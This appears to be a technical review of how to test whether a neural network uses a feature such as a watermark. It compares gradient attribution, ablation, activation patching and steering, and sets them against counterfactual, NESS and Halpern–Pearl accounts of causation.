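Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable network. Then every decision rule based on the credit satisfies

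specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the credit and flipped a coin would do as well.

The proof uses the baseline. When the output depends on only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's credit at f(x) − E[f(X)], the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline. The behaviour near x determines the first term, but the second also depends on behaviour further away. Adjusting the slope further from x can therefore give the feature any credit, so the feature can have the same credit in two networks that behave in opposite ways near x.

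For instance, let m be the darkness of a mark, with m = 0.5 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. One network always outputs 0. In another, the output falls from 0 to −0.25 as m goes from 0 to 0.25, then rises at the same rate, passing through 0 at m = 0.5. The mark gets zero credit in both networks because each gives the same output for the picture and the baseline. But making the mark slightly darker or lighter changes the second network's output.

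The theorem does not cover marks that are either present or absent, but credit can be misleading there too. Take the unit from the previous section that is 1 when a picture has either the mark or a white background, but not both. Suppose the picture has both and the baseline has neither. Adding the mark first raises the unit's value from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the value from 1 to 0. The mark's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0, although removing the mark from this picture would change the unit's value from 0 to 1.

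Given these results, we can't infer from low credit alone that a network doesn't use a feature. The results don't imply that low credit is usually misleading, because the theorem concerns worst-case networks. The theorem also doesn't apply if the possible networks are all linear, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Completeness can also be used safely if the baseline differs from the picture only in the mark. The mark's total credit then equals the change in output from removing it, but running the network on the two pictures gives the same number without any attribution.

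Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weaker evidence about a watermark that covers many pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the feature many times and observing the output. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This calculation assumes that the network's output cannot change too abruptly.

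### Credit as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept all this and make a weaker claim for the method. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then check with exact patching or more rigorous methods. Missing an important part is worse for this purpose than flagging an unimportant one, since later tests can rule out false positives. Nanda found that attribution patching worked reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

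Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the gap between the largest and smallest effects. Most of the error came from non-linear responses in later parts of the network. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so a researcher who used it as a first pass and followed up only the top 20 heads would have missed that head.

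Saturation is one cause of such misses. Attention heads assign weights to earlier positions, and a position with a tiny weight barely affects the gradient. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a weight α becomes large only after the underlying score rises by about log(1/α), or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. The effect of a small change is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

Researchers can correct many of these errors with little computation. Zhang and Wang calculate a reliability score for each part and, where the score is poor, add a term for the curvature of the output. On one GPT-2 task, correcting only the flagged parts achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and used exact patches on a few parts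 to correct the rest. Still, attribution patching may not work on a new model. In π0.5, a model that controls robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and exact patching (r = 0.089).

Agreement between attribution methods does not replace such checks. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to divide the credit for one probe's output among 116 units of the autoencoder. The three methods' rankings of the units correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but correlated at no more than 0.28 with how much each unit changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful"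 over "awful". Part of this gap may arise because the methods assigned credit for the probe's output, and a probe can rely on information that GPT-2 does not use.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and tested how well the credit identified the units whose activations had changed. The score was 0.792 when they added a clause expressing an opinion, but 0.520, barely above chance (0.5), when they deleted the word that expressed one. The second result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use credit to show that a feature no longer matters, although deleting a word from a sentence is not the same as training a network to ignore it.

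Evaluations like these need a right answer to compare with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that there is no true attribution, and *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that most metrics therefore only rank methods against each other. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) build on a collection of artificial birds whose beaks, wings and other parts determine their class. They remove one part at a time and take the change in the network's output as that part's true importance. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are familiar to the network. Tests on these birds and on other kinds of data revealed significant limitations in nine widely used methods.

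This standard assumes that use means the effect of removing a feature, which is one side of the dispute about what use means. If a network could recognize a bird equally well by its beak or its wings, removing either one alone would change nothing, so both would have a true importance of zero. A method that split the credit equally between them would count as wrong, even though handling such cases was one of the main reasons to define use as a share of the credit.

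## The view that use is dependence: change the feature and the output changes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure how much a part of a bird matters by removing it and recording how the output changes. This follows the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation, in which an event depends causally on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. To judge this, we imagine a situation as close as possible to the real one. The past is the same, what Lewis called a small miracle prevents the earlier event, and everything afterwards follows the usual laws. Lewis also counted chains of such dependence as causation, which helps his theory handle some cases of redundant causes.

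Applied to networks, the view says that a network uses a feature on a given input if its output would be different were the feature different. If f is the network, x a picture with the watermark, and x′ the same picture without it, the network uses the watermark on x when

f(x) ≠ f(x′).

The best argument for this view is that it matches what people worry about in practice. Someone who retrains VGG-16 wants the watermark to stop changing answers, regardless of whether a probe can detect it or a heat map highlights it. The test also requires no access to the network's internals, and it gives the right result for all four example networks. Removing the watermark from a picture of a carton changes the output of every network except the disconnected one.

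It is hard to change a feature in the input without changing anything else. Painting over a watermark leaves a smooth patch that may itself affect the output, and nobody can remove a patient's age from a photograph. Researchers also want to know which parts of a network are responsible. For both reasons, they often change a carrier of the feature inside the network instead. This works much like Lewis's small miracle, in that earlier activations stay the same, one value changes, and later layers respond as usual.

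### Ablation

The simplest internal test removes a part's information by overwriting its activation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write M(x) for the normal output on input x, and M_A(x, a) for the output when part A has the value a instead of its normal value A(x). The main kinds of ablation differ in how they choose a:

- **Zero ablation** sets a to 0.
- **Mean ablation** uses the part's average activation over a set of inputs.
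- **Resample ablation** uses the part's activation on another input, chosen at random.
- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that disturbs the output least on average.

If L measures the difference between two outputs and is 0 when they agree, the effect of the ablation is

Δ = E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where the average runs over inputs X, and over the random choice of a in resample ablation. Optimal ablation picks the constant a that makes Δ smallest.

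The choice of ablation method affects the result even in the single-route network. Suppose half the pictures carry the mark, and L is the squared difference. Setting u1 to 0 gives the right output for unmarked pictures and is off by 1 for marked ones, so Δ is 0.5. Resampling gives the wrong output half the time, so Δ is also 0.5. Mean ablation sets u1 to 0.5, so the output is off by 0.5 on every picture and Δ is 0.25. No constant does better, so optimal ablation also gives 0.25. All four methods remove all the information u1 carries about the picture, but the measured effects differ by a factor of two.

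### Activation patching

Ablating a part disrupts everything it contributes to. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablation could damage the answer by disrupting how the model handles English, landmarks, or locations. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only which landmark is involved, so parts that respond to any English sentence about a location should behave as before. For the watermark, the two inputs would be the same picture with and without the mark.

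Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. **Clean run:** run the model on the original input and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** run it on an input that differs in the feature of interest, and record the output.
3. **Patched run:** run it on the corrupted input again, but overwrite one part's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

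They recommend measuring the output by the logit difference, LD, which is the score for the original answer minus the score for the corrupted input's answer. The patching effect is the share of the lost difference that the patch restores:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 3/6 = 0.5.

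Restoring a damaged run in this way is called denoising. Noising instead starts from the clean input, inserts one activation from the corrupted run, and measures how much the output degrades. If denoising brings back the original output, the patched value was sufficient to restore it, since every other part started from the corrupted input. If noising breaks the output even though every other part started from the clean input, the patched part's clean value was necessary to maintain it.

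Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with two logical gates. In an AND gate, the output requires both A and B, so noising either one breaks the output, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. In an OR gate, either input is enough, so denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one doesn't break it.

### The level of the intervention decides the verdict

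The table shows how the example networks' outputs change for a picture of a carton. The clean picture has the mark and the corrupted one does not. Here zero ablation gives the same results as noising, because every unit is 0 when there is no mark.

| Intervention | Single-route | Two-copy | Backup | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark from the picture | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
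| Noise u1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Noise u2 | no u2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | no u2 |
| Noise u1 and u2 together | no u2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | no u2 |
| Denoise u1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Denoise u2 | no u2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | no u2 |

Noising u1 changes the output of only the single-route network, so it doesn't distinguish the two-copy and backup networks from the disconnected one. Denoising either copy changes the output of the two-copy network. In the backup network, only denoising u1 does, because u2 is 0 in the clean run and copying that value into the corrupted run has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as "or" gates, but that comparison fits the two-copy network better, because denoising either input of an "or" gate changes its output.

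The result of the dependence test therefore depends on what the experimenter changes. Changing the picture tests whether the network uses the mark, while changing u1 tests whether it needs that carrier. If a team noised every unit of a retrained network one at a time and saw no change, it could not conclude that the network had stopped using the mark. Noising all the carriers at once would show whether these networks still use the mark, but the team would have to know which units are carriers. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since even 20 candidate units have more than a million combinations.

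Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show exactly how far noising and denoising can differ. Call the outputs of the four runs Y_clean, Y_noised, Y_denoised and Y_corrupted. The noising effect is Y_clean − Y_noised, and the denoising effect is Y_denoised − Y_corrupted. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction

INT = Y_clean − Y_denoised − Y_noised + Y_corrupted,

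which measures how much the part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For u1 in both the two-copy and the backup network, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. That cancels a denoising effect of 1 and leaves a noising effect of 0.

The interaction vanishes if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to grow with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads. The rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.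 A ranking by noising alone can therefore be close to arbitrary if the clean and corrupted inputs differ a lot.

The effects of ablation are not additive either. In the same study, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with activations from sentences with unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads that researchers consider responsible for the task lowered it more.

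Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why patching one part at a time can miss such interactions completely. Suppose head A feeds head B, with outputs a and b, and B normally computes b = ma + c. Patching A lets B respond, so b − ma − c stays at 0. Patching B alone leaves A at its clean value a₀, so a − a₀ is 0. The product

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

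is therefore 0 in every single-part experiment, and no such experiment can reveal whether the output depends on it. Only patching both heads can. When Kadu and colleagues did this for two heads in GPT-2 small's name task, changing the first altered the second's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. In that case, the effect measured for one head did carry over when the other changed.

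### The replacement value

Setting a unit to zero may give it a value that it never normally takes. Suppose a unit u has the value 5 on every picture, and the output is y = C + u − 5. The unit carries no information about the picture, but setting it to 0 changes an output of 1 to −4. Mean ablation would keep the unit at 5 and leave the output unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (a 2026 paper on the consistency of language model circuits) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. Mean ablation can also give a unit a value that it never takes, such as 0.5 for a unit that is always 0 or 1. Resampling uses only values that the unit does take, although they may be inconsistent with the rest of the input.

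Li and Janson distinguish the damage a replacement does by deleting information that later layers need from the damage it can do by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, setting u1 to 1 on an unmarked picture makes the later layers respond as if the mark were there. Only the damage from deletion shows that the network needed the information. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by using the least disruptive constant as the replacement.

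On the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. Optimal ablation has the smallest effect by definition, so these figures can't exceed 100%, but they are so low that most of the damage from the usual methods seems to come from the replacement value. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking produced by patching in activations from a sentence with random names, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

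The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a word for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", with adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word. When they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. In GPT-2 small's name task, they looked for three heads that copy the name and two that detect repeated names. Judged by the probability of the right name, each method found only one of the five. Swapping found a head that copies the name, and noise found one that detects repeated names.

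Noise also made one helpful head appear to harm performance, apparently because the head no longer behaved normally. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't enter on ordinary text, and they recommend swapping words instead. They do not dismiss the results from noise, though. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave sharper peaks than noise did.

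More recent comparisons suggest that zero ablation is often good enough. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (a 2025 study of seven language models) used both zero and mean ablation on the units most involved in grammar. The resulting losses correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, whose average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples.

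The choice of replacement value can still affect which methods look reliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests ways of finding a model's important parts by replacing all the others. Gradient-based methods that did well when the replacement values came from another input did much worse when the values were zero. Much of the early evidence about replacement values comes from GPT-2, so it may overstate the problem for newer models. Comparing results from zero and mean replacement would quickly show whether the problem arises in a given network.

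### Steering and dormant routes

Steering changes an activation without copying it from a particular run. The experimenter adds a multiple of some direction v,

h′ = h + αv,

and checks whether the output moves as intended. A common choice for v is the average activation with the feature minus the average without it. Steering shows what a carrier can do, which may differ from what it normally does. In the backup network, adding 1 to u2 on an unmarked picture changes the output from 0 to 1, although u2 normally stays at 0.

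Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network in which steering can change the answer through a unit that is inactive on natural activations. The unit computes max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4). The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, and the unit is 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit to 0.5, while the units that normally signal class A are both 0. The answer still changes to A, which seems to confirm that the direction carries the class. With the second class B activation, the answer changes through a unit that class A does use.

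Patching a direction can fail in a similar way. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied patches that change an activation only along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v,

where h_A comes from the first input and h_B from the second. Consider two units in one layer. The first, h1, equals S but has no connection to the output. The second, h2, is 0 on every picture but would affect the output if it were not. The information about the mark actually travels through a third unit, h3 = S, elsewhere in the network, and the output is y = 2h2 + h3.

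We now patch only h1 and h2 from a marked picture into an unmarked one. This changes their values from (0, 0) to (1, 0), while h3 stays at 0.

- Along h1 alone, the patch gives (1, 0), so y stays at 0.
- Along h2 alone, it gives (0, 0), so y stays at 0.
- Patching both units completely gives (1, 0), so y stays at 0.
- Along v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference in v·h is 1/√2, and the patch gives (0.5, 0.5). The output becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1.

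The last patch makes the output respond as if the watermark were present, through a route the network never uses. It works because h1 differs between the pictures and h2 can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call h1's direction disconnected and h2's dormant, and call the misleading result an interpretability illusion. For a retrained network, such a patch could wrongly suggest that the watermark still drives the output.

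They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search, which uses gradients to find the direction whose patch best produces a desired output. In the name task, patching a direction among the units of layer 8 reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7%. Without the direction's disconnected part, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole set of units increased the lead by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, or 127.5% without the disconnected part. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name overtakes the right one on average.

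Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on a version of layer 8's units with random weights and added the resulting change to the real output. That change had an even larger effect than the original direction, so success seems to depend more on where these units are in the network than on what they learned. They expect the problem to be common and recommend searching the residual stream at points through which all the relevant information must pass.

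### Whether the result is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these results as facts about how a network's activations are arranged, and argue that the test for illusions would reject directions that everyone accepts. In a version of the example where h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, the obvious carrier is h3. Patching h3 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. If one treats all three units as a single component and removes the part of h3's direction that cannot affect the output, the remaining patch gives an output of only 1.8.

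This calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they say would make the loss even larger. But the rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The accepted direction therefore passes, and so does the misleading one, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. The test can tell the two apart only when the real route lies outside the patched component, as in the watermark example, where h2 is all that remains and patching it has no effect.

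Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The layer 8 direction changed the model's choice between the names in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant, since they have seen success rates of about 85% on another task. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads contribute to the choice, so changing a single component should not be expected to reverse the answer. The results Makelov and colleagues report on GPT-2 XL do not have this weakness. Patches often changed which fact that model recalled, and the effect disappeared once the disconnected part was removed.

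Both sides can accept that the patches change the output, but they disagree about what this shows. A dormant route could affect the output under some intervention, but it contributes nothing on ordinary inputs, so it does not count as use in the sense that matters for the watermark.

### States the network does not normally enter

Grant and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond deliberate searches. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that such combinations arise for nearly every shape; the exception is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produced unnatural activations in practice.

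The example networks show why avoiding all such states would be a mistake. In the two-copy network, u1 and u2 are always both 0 or both 1, so noising only one creates a state that no picture produces. Without that state, nobody could tell that each copy is enough by itself. In the backup network, noising u1 switches on u2. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Whether this is harmful depends on the claim. Switching on u2 helps to show that the network has a backup, but it misleads anyone who concludes that u1 does nothing on ordinary pictures. Changes that don't affect later layers are harmless to most claims.

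Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so switching them off showed which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on them. They also measured how far each altered activation was from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance, because the altered activations tended to be closer to natural ones when an intervention succeeded through a planted pathway than when it succeeded genuinely. A normal-looking activation therefore does not guarantee that the intervention worked by the normal route.

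Their own test instead restricts each unit in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that also accounts for combinations helped in some cases, but no method worked reliably in all of them.

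Hidden pathways were much more likely to matter when the method searched for a direction. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not help when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that actually carry the information.

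In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from ordinary patching, steering or unrestricted search appeared to rely on units outside their normal ranges. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the main known directions. It produced 154 successes on a grammar task, and 49 of them appeared to rely on such units. Nobody knows whether those 49 used a hidden pathway, and the test would have missed nearly all pathways that work through unusual combinations. Still, a successful patch is better evidence of use if it replaces a whole activation with one from another input than if it uses a direction found by searching for the desired answer.

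## The view that one of several sufficient causes is still a cause

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the bottle shatters. Either rock would have been enough, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. If an effect must depend on its causes, then neither throw was a cause. But the rocks plainly broke the bottle, so an effect can have a cause it does not depend on.

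*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a version of the story in which the rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. This is overdetermination, where two causes act at once and each would have been enough. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) analyses a version in which Suzy's rock arrives first and the bottle is already broken when Billy's gets there. This is preemption, where one cause prevents a second, sufficient cause from acting. Billy's throw is a cause when the rocks hit together but not when Suzy's arrives first, even though the bottle would break without his throw in both cases.

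The two-copy network is a case of overdetermination, because the mark sets both u1 and u2 to 1. The backup network is a case of preemption, because u1 keeps u2 at 0. Whole features can also be redundant. Suppose a network computes y = max(S, C), so that either the mark or the shape is enough for "carton". On a picture of a marked carton, removing either feature alone leaves y unchanged. A team that tested only marked cartons, removing one feature at a time, would conclude that the network uses neither feature.

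### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Legal scholars needed a test of causation that would not let a defendant escape liability just because someone else's act would have done the same harm. Hart and Honoré proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, and Wright developed it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states that, under this test, event A caused event B if some set of events that occurred, including A, was sufficient for B but would not have been sufficient without A.

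*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, defines it using causal graphs. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the equation for that outcome yields it whatever values the other variables take. Anything that passes the test under this definition is a direct cause, and a chain of direct causes also counts as causation.

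For this test, the effect is the answer "carton", meaning that y is at least 1. In the two-copy network, u1 = 1 guarantees this answer whatever u2 does, and removing u1 = 1 leaves an empty set, which guarantees nothing. So u1 is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is u2. In the backup network, u1 = 1 again guarantees the answer. But u2 = 0 guarantees nothing by itself and adds nothing to a set that already contains u1 = 1, so only u1 is a cause. Beckers illustrates this structure with a trainee assassin who shoots the victim, and a supervisor who would have shot only if the trainee had not. The trainee's shot alone is the cause of death.

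### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl kept Lewis's question about what would have happened otherwise, but they allow some variables to stay fixed while one asks it. In Halpern's modified version, the variables X, with values x, are a cause of the effect φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** X actually has the values x, and φ actually occurs.
- **AC2:** There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ fails when X is set to x′ and W is held at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
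- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Without AC3, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as the cause of a fire. If X contains several variables, Halpern calls each one part of a cause. Anything that passes the simple dependence test is a cause, because W can be empty.

In the two-copy network, setting u1 to 0 leaves y at 1, whether or not u2 is held at its actual value of 1. Setting both units to 0 lowers y to 0, so the pair is the cause and each unit is part of it. In the backup network, holding u2 at its actual value of 0 and setting u1 to 0 gives y = 0 + 0 = 0, so u1 is a cause by itself. Changing u2 cannot bring y below 1 while u1 works, and AC3 excludes the pair because u1 alone is enough.

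| Test on a marked carton | Single-route: u1 | Two-copy: u1, u2 | Backup: u1, u2 | Disconnected: u1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | cause | no, no | no, no | no |
| NESS | cause | cause, cause | cause, no | no |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | cause | part, part | cause, no | no |

AC2 also suggests measuring the direct effect of u1 by ablating it while freezing u2 at its normal value. This experiment can distinguish overdetermination from preemption because the two-copy network still answers "carton", but the backup network doesn't.

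The result can depend on how later parts combine the copies. Suppose the two-copy network had three more units, a = u1(1 − u2), b = u2(1 − u1) and c = u1u2, with y = a + b + c. Its output would be the same on every picture. But if we hold a and b at their actual value of 0 and set u1 to 0, c and y also become 0, so u1 is now a cause by itself. Halpern gives an equivalent example about a forest fire and considers this an advantage, since the extra variables describe how the effect came about. A neural network's wiring is fixed, but researchers still choose whether to treat units, heads or whole layers as the variables.

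### Mueller's argument about ablation

Mueller argues that interpretability research assumes the counterfactual theory of causation and inherits two of its problems. The first is that ablating one part at a time misses redundant causes. A layer has many units that act at the same time, and some probably have similar effects. Engineers can often delete much of a network with little loss in performance, which also suggests redundancy.

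The copies need not be exact. Mueller imagines one unit that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a unit that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may always be active together, so removing either one has little effect. Only more varied data would show that they detect different things.

Even in real networks, where scores are continuous and every contributor should have some measurable effect, that effect can be very small. Suppose a score is 0.05 with neither of two units active, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Ablating either unit lowers the score by about 0.05, while ablating both lowers it by about 0.95. Mueller points out that researchers usually keep only parts whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a threshold of 0.1 would exclude both units here. Mueller also argues that missing a few parts can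 matter, because networks may encode some kinds of features more redundantly than others, and researchers would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

Mueller says that in cases of preemption, simple ablation finds the active cause but misses the one in reserve. That is true only if the reserve cause doesn't fully compensate for the loss of the active one. In the backup network it compensates fully, so ablating either unit alone changes nothing.

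The second problem is that dependence is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been safe anyway. A network with the same structure is

u = S, v = u, y = 1 − u(1 − v).

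On a marked picture, all three values are 1. Setting v to 0 lowers y to 0, so y depends on v. In turn, v depends on u. But setting u to 0 and letting v respond gives y = 1 − 0 = 1, the same as before. Someone following the arrows in a diagram of these dependences would wrongly conclude that removing the mark changes the answer.

Mueller cites a set of conditions from Halpern under which dependence carries over from A through B to C. A must be able to give B each of its possible values, and every path from A to C must run through B. Single units rarely meet the second condition because there are usually many other paths. The entire residual stream between two layers could meet it, but it is too large to interpret. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

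Keeping only parts that affect the final output can also leave out what activates those parts. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4". They found an internal unit that promotes the next item, but their diagram did not show what activates it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that unit's activation as the target instead of the output. The new diagram showed units for particular numbers feeding units for lists of numbers, which fed units for increasing sequences.

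Mueller's main practical advice is to inject activations as well as remove them. A part belongs in the explanation if ablating it weakens the behaviour, or if giving it a high activation when it is normally inactive produces the behaviour. This test finds both copies in the two-copy network but, like steering, it also picks out u2 in the backup network, even though u2 does nothing on ordinary pictures. Injection therefore finds parts that could cause the output. Finding out which of them do still requires freezing the other parts at their normal values.

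Mueller doesn't recommend abandoning the counterfactual theory, since researchers can intervene on networks far more easily than on most systems. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect by itself. Philosophers have sometimes been less cautious. *Representation in large language models*, for example, calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks.

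### Evidence of parallel copies

Later studies have found many cases where a group of parts matters much more than any one member. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for redundancy by comparing noising with denoising. It added a third gate, the "adder", to Heimersheim and Nanda's "and" and "or" gates. An adder's inputs show up in both tests. The paper found "or" gates in language models, typically linking several backup paths for the same function.

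This does not show whether the paths act at the same time, because u1 in the backup network would also count as an input to an "or" gate, even though u2 is inactive. The classification also depends on matching the thresholds for the two tests. Chen and colleagues warn that mismatched thresholds can make adders look like other gates.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take both pictures and text, in cases where a picture conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 attention heads changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any single head did not. Yet ablating one head still reduced the score margin of the answer based on prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The heads' contributions add up, so each affects the margin even though none alone decides the answer in these cases. The effect is therefore overdetermined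 when measured by the answer, but not when measured by the margin. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a language model with 125 million parameters, in which some units explicitly compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating it changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of prediction error. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output increased the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. The ratio was 228 for the direction of a second unit, which tracked sentence boundaries.

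Oskin concludes that training spreads each feature over many carriers, and that researchers who ablate only units will underestimate how much features matter. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show that any one carrier would be enough on its own. The ratios may also exaggerate the difference, because a random direction in the layer's 768-dimensional output may capture little of its variation. A stricter control would use a direction that captures as much variation as the tested one but has a different meaning.

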